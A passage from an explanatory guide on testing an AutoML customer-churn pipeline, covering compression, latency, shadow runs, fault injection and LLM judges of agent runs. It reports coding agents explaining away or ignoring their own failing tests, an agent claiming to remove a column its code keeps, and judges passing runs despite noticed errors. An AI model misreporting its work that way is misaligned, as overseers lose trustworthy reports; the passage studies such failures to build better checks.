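If the pipeline only converts the model, the probabilities should barely change, and a tolerance of 0.0001 may be realistic. Compression causes larger differences. Suppose the service flags customers with a probability of at least 0.50:

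| Customer | Before compression | After compression | Flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.91 | 0.90 | Stays on |
| B | 0.52 | 0.49 | Changes to off |
| C | 0.47 | 0.51 | Changes to on |
| D | 0.08 | 0.08 | Stays off |

No probability moves by more than 0.04, so all four customers pass a tolerance of 0.05, but two of the four flags change. The test therefore also needs a limit on the number of changed flags.

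Overall scores can hide these changes completely. Here is a possible result for 10,000 test customers, 500 of whom left:

| | Flagged only before | Flagged both times | Flagged only after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers who left | 30 | 370 | 30 |
| Loyal customers | 90 | 710 | 90 |

Both versions flag 400 leavers and 800 loyal customers, so recall stays at 80%, precision at 33% and accuracy at 91%. But 240 customers received a different answer. For 120 of them the new answer is wrong (30 missed leavers and 90 new false alarms), and for the other 120 it is now right. *Displacement Is Not Direction* (2026) separates losses and gains in this way for compressed language models. The change in accuracy depends only on the difference between them:

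change in accuracy = (gains − losses) / customers = (120 − 120) / 10,000 = 0

Two models that are each 91% accurate can disagree on up to 18% of customers if they never get the same customer wrong. *Smaller Models, Unexpected Costs* (2026) gives the extreme case, in which two models with 50% accuracy on a yes-or-no question disagree every time.

Whether 240 changes are acceptable depends on who they affect. The manager might not mind if the changes are spread evenly, but would probably object if the 30 newly missed leavers were all on the premium plan, so the comparison should list the changes by customer group.

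Restarting the model, using different software to run it or processing inputs in different batches can also change its outputs. *Sirius-Tiamat* (2026) describes work by Blagojevich and Sunderland that counts only the changes beyond those. If a restart alone changes five of the telecom flags, about 235 of the 240 changes are due to compression. Flags are most likely to change for customers close to the cut-off. In a study of language models compressed to 4 bits, cited in *One Model, Two Precisions* (2026), the damage fell disproportionately on cases where the original model was already unsure.

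Compression can also go wrong because of the data used to set it up. The converter often needs a sample of realistic inputs to choose the range that the 8-bit numbers must cover. A generated conversion script published by Morabito and Wu had only a placeholder for that sample. If a language model fills such a gap with random numbers, the conversion may finish normally but use the wrong range. *Embedded Machine Learning for Microcontroller-Class Edge Devices* (2026) calls for both calibration data and a new validation after compression. The telecom manager may do best to skip compression, since a model that uses a few columns of customer data will probably answer within 50 milliseconds without it.

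### Testing the slowest responses

The average response time can be within the manager's limit even when some requests exceed it. Suppose the limit is 50 milliseconds, and 980 of 1,000 requests take 20 milliseconds while the other 20 take 400. The average is only 27.6 milliseconds, but one request in fifty takes eight times as long as the limit allows.

The manager's condition, read literally, allows no exceptions, and few web services can guarantee that. The specification should state a share of requests that the manager has agreed to, such as 99% within 50 milliseconds. The service in this example would fail that test. The test should measure response time from the caller's side, include the first requests after a restart, and send as many requests at once as the company expects on a busy day. It should count only responses with a model call in the trace, because a service that skips the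 model is usually very fast.

### Running beside the old process

Test records may still differ from live ones, so the new service should first run in the background, in what is often called a shadow run. It receives the same customer records as the company's existing process and logs its predictions, but nobody acts on them. If the service flagged 12% of customers in testing but flags 40% of live ones, the company can investigate before it calls the wrong people.

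The company can then start using the predictions for a small share of customers, increase that share in stages, and keep the old process ready in case it needs to switch back. A small first stage can reveal crashes and complaints, but a group of 500 customers with 25 leavers is too small to measure recall well.

### What monitoring can find only later

Some problems are visible immediately, including failed requests, slow responses, missing inputs and a sudden change in the share of customers flagged. The company should test the alerts for these problems too. In *FDE-Bench*, an alert passes only if it goes off during a deliberately caused fault and stays silent while the service is healthy.

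The company needs labels, the records of which customers left, to calculate recall and precision. If the service makes its predictions on 1 August for the rest of the month, the company can't calculate recall until September. If a competitor launches an offer in August that attracts customers who would previously have stayed, the service may still flag 12% of customers, with normal inputs and response times, while recall falls from 80% to 55%. The August monitoring wouldn't show this drop. A model trained on the wrong target could go unnoticed for just as long.

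Acting on the predictions also changes the labels. Suppose 500 customers would leave without any intervention, and the model flags 400 of them. The company offers those 400 a discount, and 200 stay. Now only 300 customers leave, 200 of whom were flagged, so the measured recall is 67% even though the model found 80% of the customers who would have left. To keep a fair measure, the company can withhold the offer from a small random group of customers, regardless of the model's predictions, and calculate recall from that group. Some customers in the group will leave who would have stayed with a discount.

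The company can't detect a breach of the postcode rule from labels, so it has to check the input columns again whenever it retrains or replaces the model.

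## Measuring how many errors the checks catch

A company that adds all these checks still needs to know how well they work. It can't learn this from the pipeline's success rate, because removing a check can raise that rate but never lower it. If 95% of runs finish and pass every check, the pipeline may be excellent, or the checks may accept almost anything.

Dutta and Moharir (2026), in *Trace Integrity for LLM Data Agents*, illustrate how misleading such a figure can be. They had Claude Haiku 4.5 answer 100 database questions by writing queries, using three versions of the prompt. Between 82% and 84% of the queries ran, but only 20% to 24% returned the right answer. About half of the right answers came from queries that failed a comparison with the reference computation. For example, a query that doesn't exclude trial accounts can still return the right region as the most profitable. The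 comparison may also have rejected some valid queries that used a different method.

### Planting known errors

Fault injection measures the checks directly. Someone plants known errors in a pipeline and counts how many the checks catch. For the telecom pipeline, the procedure could be:

1. Collect runs that a person has confirmed to be correct.
2. Copy each run and plant one error in the copy, such as accuracy in place of recall, or the postcode column under a new name.
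3. Make another copy with a harmless edit, such as a different column order.
4. Run every check on the original and both copies, with nothing to show which is which.
5. Count the alarms in each group.

The correct runs are necessary because a check that flags every run would catch every planted error. Ghafouri (2026), in *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?*, used this paired design to test language models as judges of agents that work with health records. When the judges saw only an agent's final answer, they flagged 56% of the correct runs. They flagged the faulty copies no more often, so a flag was no evidence that a run was faulty.

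The meaning of a catch rate depends on which errors were planted. In *Fidelity Is Not Enough* (2026), a study of agents that extract data from technical datasheets, a detector found all 32 planted silent failures with one language model and all 21 with another. But the planted faults withheld the same tools whose use the detector's rules check, so the paper describes the high rate as true by construction. The detector would have passed a run that used its tools on the wrong document. Someone other than the check's author should therefore help choose the errors.

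*BuggyMLE* (2026) gets more varied bugs by letting an agent plant them in machine learning projects without a fixed list of types. It keeps a bug only if automated tests confirm that the bug changes the model's performance. This filter would discard a violation of the postcode rule that barely changed the score, so tests for broken rules have to check the input columns instead.

Small tests also leave the miss rate very uncertain. If a check catches all 30 planted errors of one type, its true miss rate for that type could still be as high as 12%.

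### Four measures of a check

Four numbers describe a check that stops runs it considers faulty:

- Sensitivity = faulty runs stopped / all faulty runs
- False-alarm rate = correct runs stopped / all correct runs
- Precision = faulty runs stopped / all runs stopped
- F1 = 2 × precision × sensitivity / (precision + sensitivity)

Sensitivity is recall calculated for faulty runs instead of customers who leave. F1 is high only if precision and sensitivity are both high. Precision and F1 depend on how common faults are, unlike sensitivity and the false-alarm rate, so a test with many planted errors gives higher precision and F1 than daily use would.

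### An evaluator that scores each decision

In *A Framework for Assessing AI Agent Decisions and Outcomes in AutoML Pipelines*, Du, Ahlawat and colleagues (2026) applied fault injection to AutoML itself. They first reviewed 23 AutoML agent systems, including AutoML-Agent, MLZero and LightAutoDS-Tab. All 23 relied mainly on final results such as accuracy or a Kaggle ranking. Twenty had some form of intermediate validation, such as AutoML-Agent's three checks, and a few used scores to guide their search for a better pipeline. None reported a score for whether individual decisions were sound, separate from final performance.

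Du and colleagues propose an evaluator that reads the logs, code and models of a run without interfering. They tested its four parts separately:

| What the evaluator examines | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Individual decisions | 125 decisions, 75 of them with a planted fault | F1 of 0.919 |
| The agent's stated reasoning | 60 short passages, 48 of them flawed | 75% accuracy |
| The finished model | Five models built by AutoGluon | Weaknesses that accuracy did not show |
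| Alternative decisions | 45 alternatives, 15 for each of three stages | Final metric changed by −4.9% to +8.3% |

The 125 decisions came from five tabular datasets on subjects such as credit and house prices. The planted faults included rescaling the data before the split, fitting an encoder on test data, shuffling records that should stay in time order, building an input from the target, and using deep learning on a small dataset. The evaluator scored each decision for appropriateness, consistency, completeness, efficiency and risk, and flagged those whose scores crossed preset thresholds.

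It caught 68 of the 75 faults (a sensitivity of 90.7%) and wrongly flagged 5 of the 50 sound decisions (a false-alarm rate of 10%), which gives a precision of 93.2%. The precision is high largely because 60% of the decisions in the test were faulty. If 12% were faulty, the same sensitivity and false-alarm rate would give a precision of about 55% and an F1 of 0.69.

In the reasoning test, the evaluator correctly judged 11 of 12 passages with a logical contradiction, 9 of 12 with an invented fact, 9 of 12 with a false number and 10 of 12 sound passages. A language model without the evaluator's structure correctly judged 27% of all the passages, and simple keyword rules 28%. Both are weak comparisons, because calling every passage flawed would have scored 80% if a correct answer only meant telling flawed passages from sound ones.

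The evaluator did worst when the agent's explanation did not match its action, getting 6 of 12 correct. This category is the closest to a silent failure, such as when an agent writes that it has removed postcode but the code keeps it.

The other two tests measure the quality of the finished model. With 30% of the values missing, the house-price model's error rose by 391%, which a test on complete data would not reveal. In the test of alternative decisions, choosing a different algorithm changed the final metric by 2.7% on average, and preparing the data differently changed it by 0.7% on average. These figures can help a developer decide where to look for improvements, but they don't show which decisions violated the request.

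The F1 of 0.919 came from a prototype that used fixed rules with added random noise and made no live calls to a language model, so it does not measure a language model's performance. Over 500 repeats with different noise, F1 averaged 0.895. The experiment on alternative decisions also included simulated changes in performance. The proposed design uses Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the AutoML agent and GPT-4 as the validator, and much stronger models have since replaced both. The tests covered only tabular data and one agent system, AIDE. None of the fault types the paper lists involves a user's instruction, so the result is evidence about sound machine learning practice, not about whether a pipeline obeys a rule like the ban on postcode.

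### What a check does to 1,000 runs

The value of a check also depends on how often runs go wrong. None of these studies measured that rate for requests like the telecom manager's, so this example assumes that 120 of every 1,000 finished runs silently depart from the request. It also assumes that the check has a sensitivity of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 5%.

| | Silent departure | Correct | Total |
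|---|---|---|---|
| Check stops the run | 108 | 44 | 152 |
| Check passes the run | 12 | 836 | 848 |
| Total | 120 | 880 | 1,000 |

Before the check, 12% of the runs were wrong. Of the 848 that pass, 12 are wrong, or 1.4%. The check flags 152 runs, and 108 of them are wrong, so its precision is 71%. The other 44 are correct, but someone still has to examine or repeat them.

If only 10 of the 1,000 runs had contained a departure, the same check would have caught 9 and wrongly stopped about 50. Ghafouri makes a similar calculation for the strongest judge in the clinical study. If 5% of runs contained a fault, 63% of its warnings would be justified, compared with only 25% if 1% did. As a pipeline improves, a larger share of its alarms is false, and people may start to dismiss them.

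Now suppose the company adds another check with the same rates and stops a run if either check flags it. If the two checks miss departures independently, the new one catches 90% of the 12 that remain and leaves about one. If it misses the same departures as the old one, all 12 remain. In either case, the new check can add false alarms, about 42 more if those are also independent.

### Judges that make the same mistakes

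Two language models can easily misread a request in the same way. If both take "at least 80% of them" to mean accuracy, the model checking the work will approve the other's mistake. Researchers measure this tendency with an error correlation, which is 0 if two models' errors are unrelated and 1 if they always err on the same cases.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine language models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The average error correlation was 0.39. A standard formula converts this into the number of independent judges that would provide as much information:

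effective judges = n / (1 + (n − 1) × r) = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39) ≈ 2.2

Here n is the number of judges and r is the average correlation. All nine models were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, where independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. When all nine agreed, they were right 91% of the time. The best single model matched or beat the panel, and more complex ways of combining the votes recovered little of the lost accuracy. Some of these items are ambiguous even to people, so an "error" can be a defensible minority reading, but many requests to a pipeline are ambiguous in the same way.

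More accurate judges can share more of their errors. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had language models choose the better of two responses. Ten judgments from five small models, each used with two prompts, were worth about 3.5 independent ones. Three leading models from different companies (GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5) were right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors were correlated at 0.56. All three made the same mistake 7.7 times as often as independent judges would.

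The effect on the telecom example is easy to estimate. If each check misses a share m of the departures, both miss

m² + r × m × (1 − m)

With m at 0.1, the results for the 120 departures are:

| Error correlation | Departures that both checks miss |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.2 |
| 0.21, the average for the ten judgments | 3.5 |
| 0.56, the average for the three leading models | 7.2 |
| 1 | 12 |

The correlations come from a different task and cover all errors, not only missed faults, so the middle rows are rough estimates. They still suggest that a second language model might catch fewer than half of the faults the first one missed.

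### Agents that check their own work

Code and its checks can share the same misreading of the specification, and the extreme case is an agent that tests its own code. *Multi-step SWE* (2026) found that the tests an agent writes follow its own interpretation, so they confirm a misreading instead of exposing it.

Luo, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?*, measured how useful an agent's checks of its own work are. They ran ten language models as agents on 89 command-line tasks. For each run, three language models, one of them also among the ten agents, identified when the agent first had a complete solution. The researchers then recreated that point in the run and applied the benchmark's official test, so they knew whether the solution was right when the agent began to check it.

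The agents checked their solution in 99.5% of cases but detected only 61.4% of the wrong ones. They repaired about half of the errors they detected. When a check reported an error, the solution was wrong 92.7% of the time. Passing a check was much weaker evidence that a solution was right. On average, 32% of the first solutions were right, compared with 52% of those that passed the agent's own check. Similarly, *FeatureArc* (2026) reports that when agents added features to software in stages, only 52.7% of the stages that ended with a passing self-test also passed the hidden tests.

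Stronger models did not catch a larger share of their own errors. GPT-5.5 caught 50% of its wrong solutions, while the much smaller Qwen3.5-9B caught 70%. GPT-5.5 made fewer errors, and the ones it made were probably harder to detect.

Luo and colleagues measured checks that missed an error, but agents also overlook errors that their checks reveal. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) examined 300 failed coding tasks. In at least 43 (14.3%), the agent's own output named a test that later failed in grading, and the last mention of that test still reported a failure. *Multi-step SWE* also describes agents that explained away evidence of a defect or stopped despite it.

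A separate judge can also report an error and still pass the run. Ghafouri reviewed 40 cases in which a judge had wrongly accepted a false clinical value. In nine, the judge wrote that the value contradicted the health record but passed the run anyway. When ordinary code can read a test's result, the pipeline should therefore act on that result directly and stop the run if a required test fails, whatever the agent or the judge concludes.

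### Judges that see only a summary

A judge can also make mistakes because it doesn't receive the evidence. Many systems shorten long logs, and an agent that delegates work to another often receives only the result. The judge's input may then include the line "Data agent: excluded columns removed" but not which columns the code deleted.

Sheshanarayana and Goli (2026), in *Do Verifier Judgments Survive Abstraction?*, tested the effect by showing judges the same run in different forms. They used seven language models, four judging methods and about 2,200 cases from four benchmarks. Of the verdicts that were correct with the original record, 31.0% were no longer correct when a single summary action replaced several operations, 30.9% when part of the work was hidden behind another agent, and 20.3% when the earlier history was shortened.

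A lost verdict was either wrong or missing, and how often each occurred depended on the judging method. With several operations merged into one, judges that answered directly gave a wrong verdict in 15.8% of cases and no verdict in 0.7%. Judges that had to identify supporting evidence first gave a wrong verdict in 10.6% and no verdict in 24.0%. The second pattern is safer for the telecom manager, because a missing verdict can trigger a closer look while a wrong approval goes unnoticed. This advantage disappears if the pipeline treats a missing verdict as a pass.

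Restoring the hidden part of the record recovered 85.5% of the lost verdicts but lost 5.2% of those that had survived. In a smaller experiment, asking the judge again with the same shortened record recovered 23% to 33%, so some of the loss comes from the judge's ordinary inconsistency. Adding only the names of the hidden actions recovered 34% to 54%, and adding the exact record recovered 74% to 83%. A pipeline should therefore keep the full log and let the judge look up any part of it.

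It may be better not to show judges the agent's own reasoning, because a confident explanation may make a wrong number look right. In the clinical study, adding that reasoning to the full record did not improve the judges overall, and it lowered their score for detecting false values by 0.18 on a scale where 1 is perfect.

### Verdicts based on checked evidence

Evidence-first verification requires a judge to prove each fact before using it. Sanayei, Dumitru and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence-First Agentic Verification*, built a system of this kind, Sauron. For the postcode rule, it would work like this:

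1. An investigating language model searches the log and the finished files for anything relevant, a small part at a time.
2. It proposes a claim with an exact source, such as "the input columns are plan type, months and monthly charge", from the log entry that lists them.
3. A separate verifier retrieves that entry. Ordinary code compares exact values. For claims that need interpretation, another language model sees only the claim and the passage.
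4. If the source does not support the claim, the verifier rejects it and gives the reason.
5. The investigator proposes a verdict, and the system accepts it only if the verified claims are sufficient.

Sanayei and colleagues tested Sauron on 637 pairs of runs by a personal-assistant agent. Each pair had one clean run and one with a planted fault. The 13 types of fault included fabricated claims and changes that the agent reported but never saved. All the systems used GPT-5.6 Sol.

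| System | Faulty runs caught | Clean runs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Sauron | 97% | 2% |
| Autorubric, with the full record | 84% | 13% |
| Gandalf, with the full record | 74% | 7% |
| Gandalf, without the record of the run | 52% | 43% |
| Autorubric, without the record of the run | 51% | 68% |

Sauron cost $0.21 per run. When given the full record, Autorubric cost slightly more and Gandalf cost about five times as much. Sauron saves money by reading only the relevant parts of the record.

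In the researchers' own ablation of Sauron, most of the benefit came from letting the judge consult the record of the run. Removing access to the record lowered F1 from 0.96 to 0.81. Removing the verification of claims lowered it only to 0.93 and cut the cost by 40%. However, verification also produces a list of the sources behind each verdict, which a person can inspect.

Sauron did worse on a benchmark of real agent errors, where its F1 was 0.53 on one set of runs and 0.68 on another. That task was harder because the system had to sort errors into 21 categories without seeing the finished files, but the results are still a reason to treat 97% as an upper estimate.

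Checking the evidence doesn't resolve what a requirement means. Sauron disagreed with human annotators on 65 of 2,586 criteria, and in all but three cases they disagreed about how to read the criterion. If the specification asks for 80% accuracy, a judge that looks for evidence first can correctly confirm from the log that accuracy is 91% and still approve the wrong model because it misread the requirement.

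### Different models and different kinds of check

There is mixed evidence for developers' common reply that a judge from another model family will not share the agent's blind spots. *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of product labelling, found an average error correlation of 0.53 between judges from the same family and 0.34 between judges from different families. In the Hossain study, leading models from different companies had an average correlation of 0.42, about the same as the 0.40 among three Gemini models. Du and colleagues chose two families to avoid shared blind spots, but their prototype made no live model calls, so it didn't test whether this works.

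Mixing strong and weak models did more to reduce the correlation between their errors, which averaged only 0.07 for a leading model paired with a small open one. But the small models were wrong much more often, and a panel of both kinds was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the three leading models alone.

Combining language models with fixed rules looks more promising. Ghafouri planted 416 faults and compared a rule-based checker with the majority verdict of six language models:

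| Planted fault | Rule-based checker | Majority of judges |
|---|---|---|
| Required laboratory check skipped | 100% | 95% |
| Laboratory result ignored | 100% | 85% |
| Action reported but never carried out | 100% | 90% |
| False value reported | 70% | 35% |
| Wrong unit | 30% | 100% |
| Wrong code for a drug, test or referral | 0% | 100% |
| All 416 faults | 71% | 87% |

Together, the rules and the judges caught 97% of the errors. If their misses were independent, they would have caught 1 − 0.29 × 0.13, or 96%, so they showed no sign of tending to miss the same errors. Combining the six judges with each other helped much less, raising the difference between detection and false-alarm rates from 0.81 for the best single judge to about 0.85.

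The study can't show how many false alarms the rules would add, because Ghafouri selected the correct runs partly by requiring them to pass the same rules. It also used short, simulated tasks with one error each. None of these studies measured how often rules and judges make the same mistakes in an AutoML pipeline that works from a user's request. A rule written from a misread specification would share the misreading with every judge that uses it.

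### Choosing checks and deciding where a person signs off

A check is worth adding if the harm it prevents exceeds what it costs:

departures caught × H > false alarms × A + runs checked × C

H is the harm from one missed departure, A is the cost of handling a false alarm, and C is the computing cost per run. Suppose A is $200 of someone's time and C is $1. Over the 1,000 runs, the first check raises 44 false alarms and catches 108 departures. It costs 44 × $200 + 1,000 × $1 = $9,800, or about $91 per departure caught, so it pays for itself if H is higher than that.

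| Check | Departures caught | Harm per departure at which it pays |
|---|---|---|
| First check | 108 | $91 |
| Second check, independent misses | 10.8 | $850 |
| Second check, error correlation of 0.56 | 4.8 | $1,900 |
| Second check, same misses | 0 | Never |

A second check is almost certainly worthwhile for a model that helps decide who gets a loan or a medical test, but it may not be for one that decides which customers receive a discount. False alarms make up most of the cost in this example, so reducing them matters more than saving on computing.

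The order of the checks also affects how much compute they use. Ordinary code that compares dates, traces columns or recalculates the metric takes almost no compute, so it can check every run and stop the obvious failures. A language model with access to the full log can then check the requirements that need interpretation. A test on isolated data comes last, because repeated use makes it less reliable.

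The company should also have a person examine a random sample of the runs that passed, because planted errors test the checks only against errors that someone thought of. If 1.4% of passed runs are wrong, a sample of 100 will contain one or two wrong runs on average and often none, so the estimate will take time to build.

A person should sign off at the points where no check can supply the answer:

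- The specification, after the system has inspected the data and before training starts. Every later check relies on it.
- Any decision to override an alarm or accept a shortfall, such as a recall of 0.78 against a required 0.80.
- Deployment, if a wrong model could do serious or irreversible harm before labels reveal the problem.

Whoever made the request, or someone who knows what they wanted, should approve the specification. An engineer may be a better judge of the deployment. Reviewers miss errors too, and the company can measure how many by occasionally adding a run with a planted error to those awaiting approval, provided it can't be deployed by accident.
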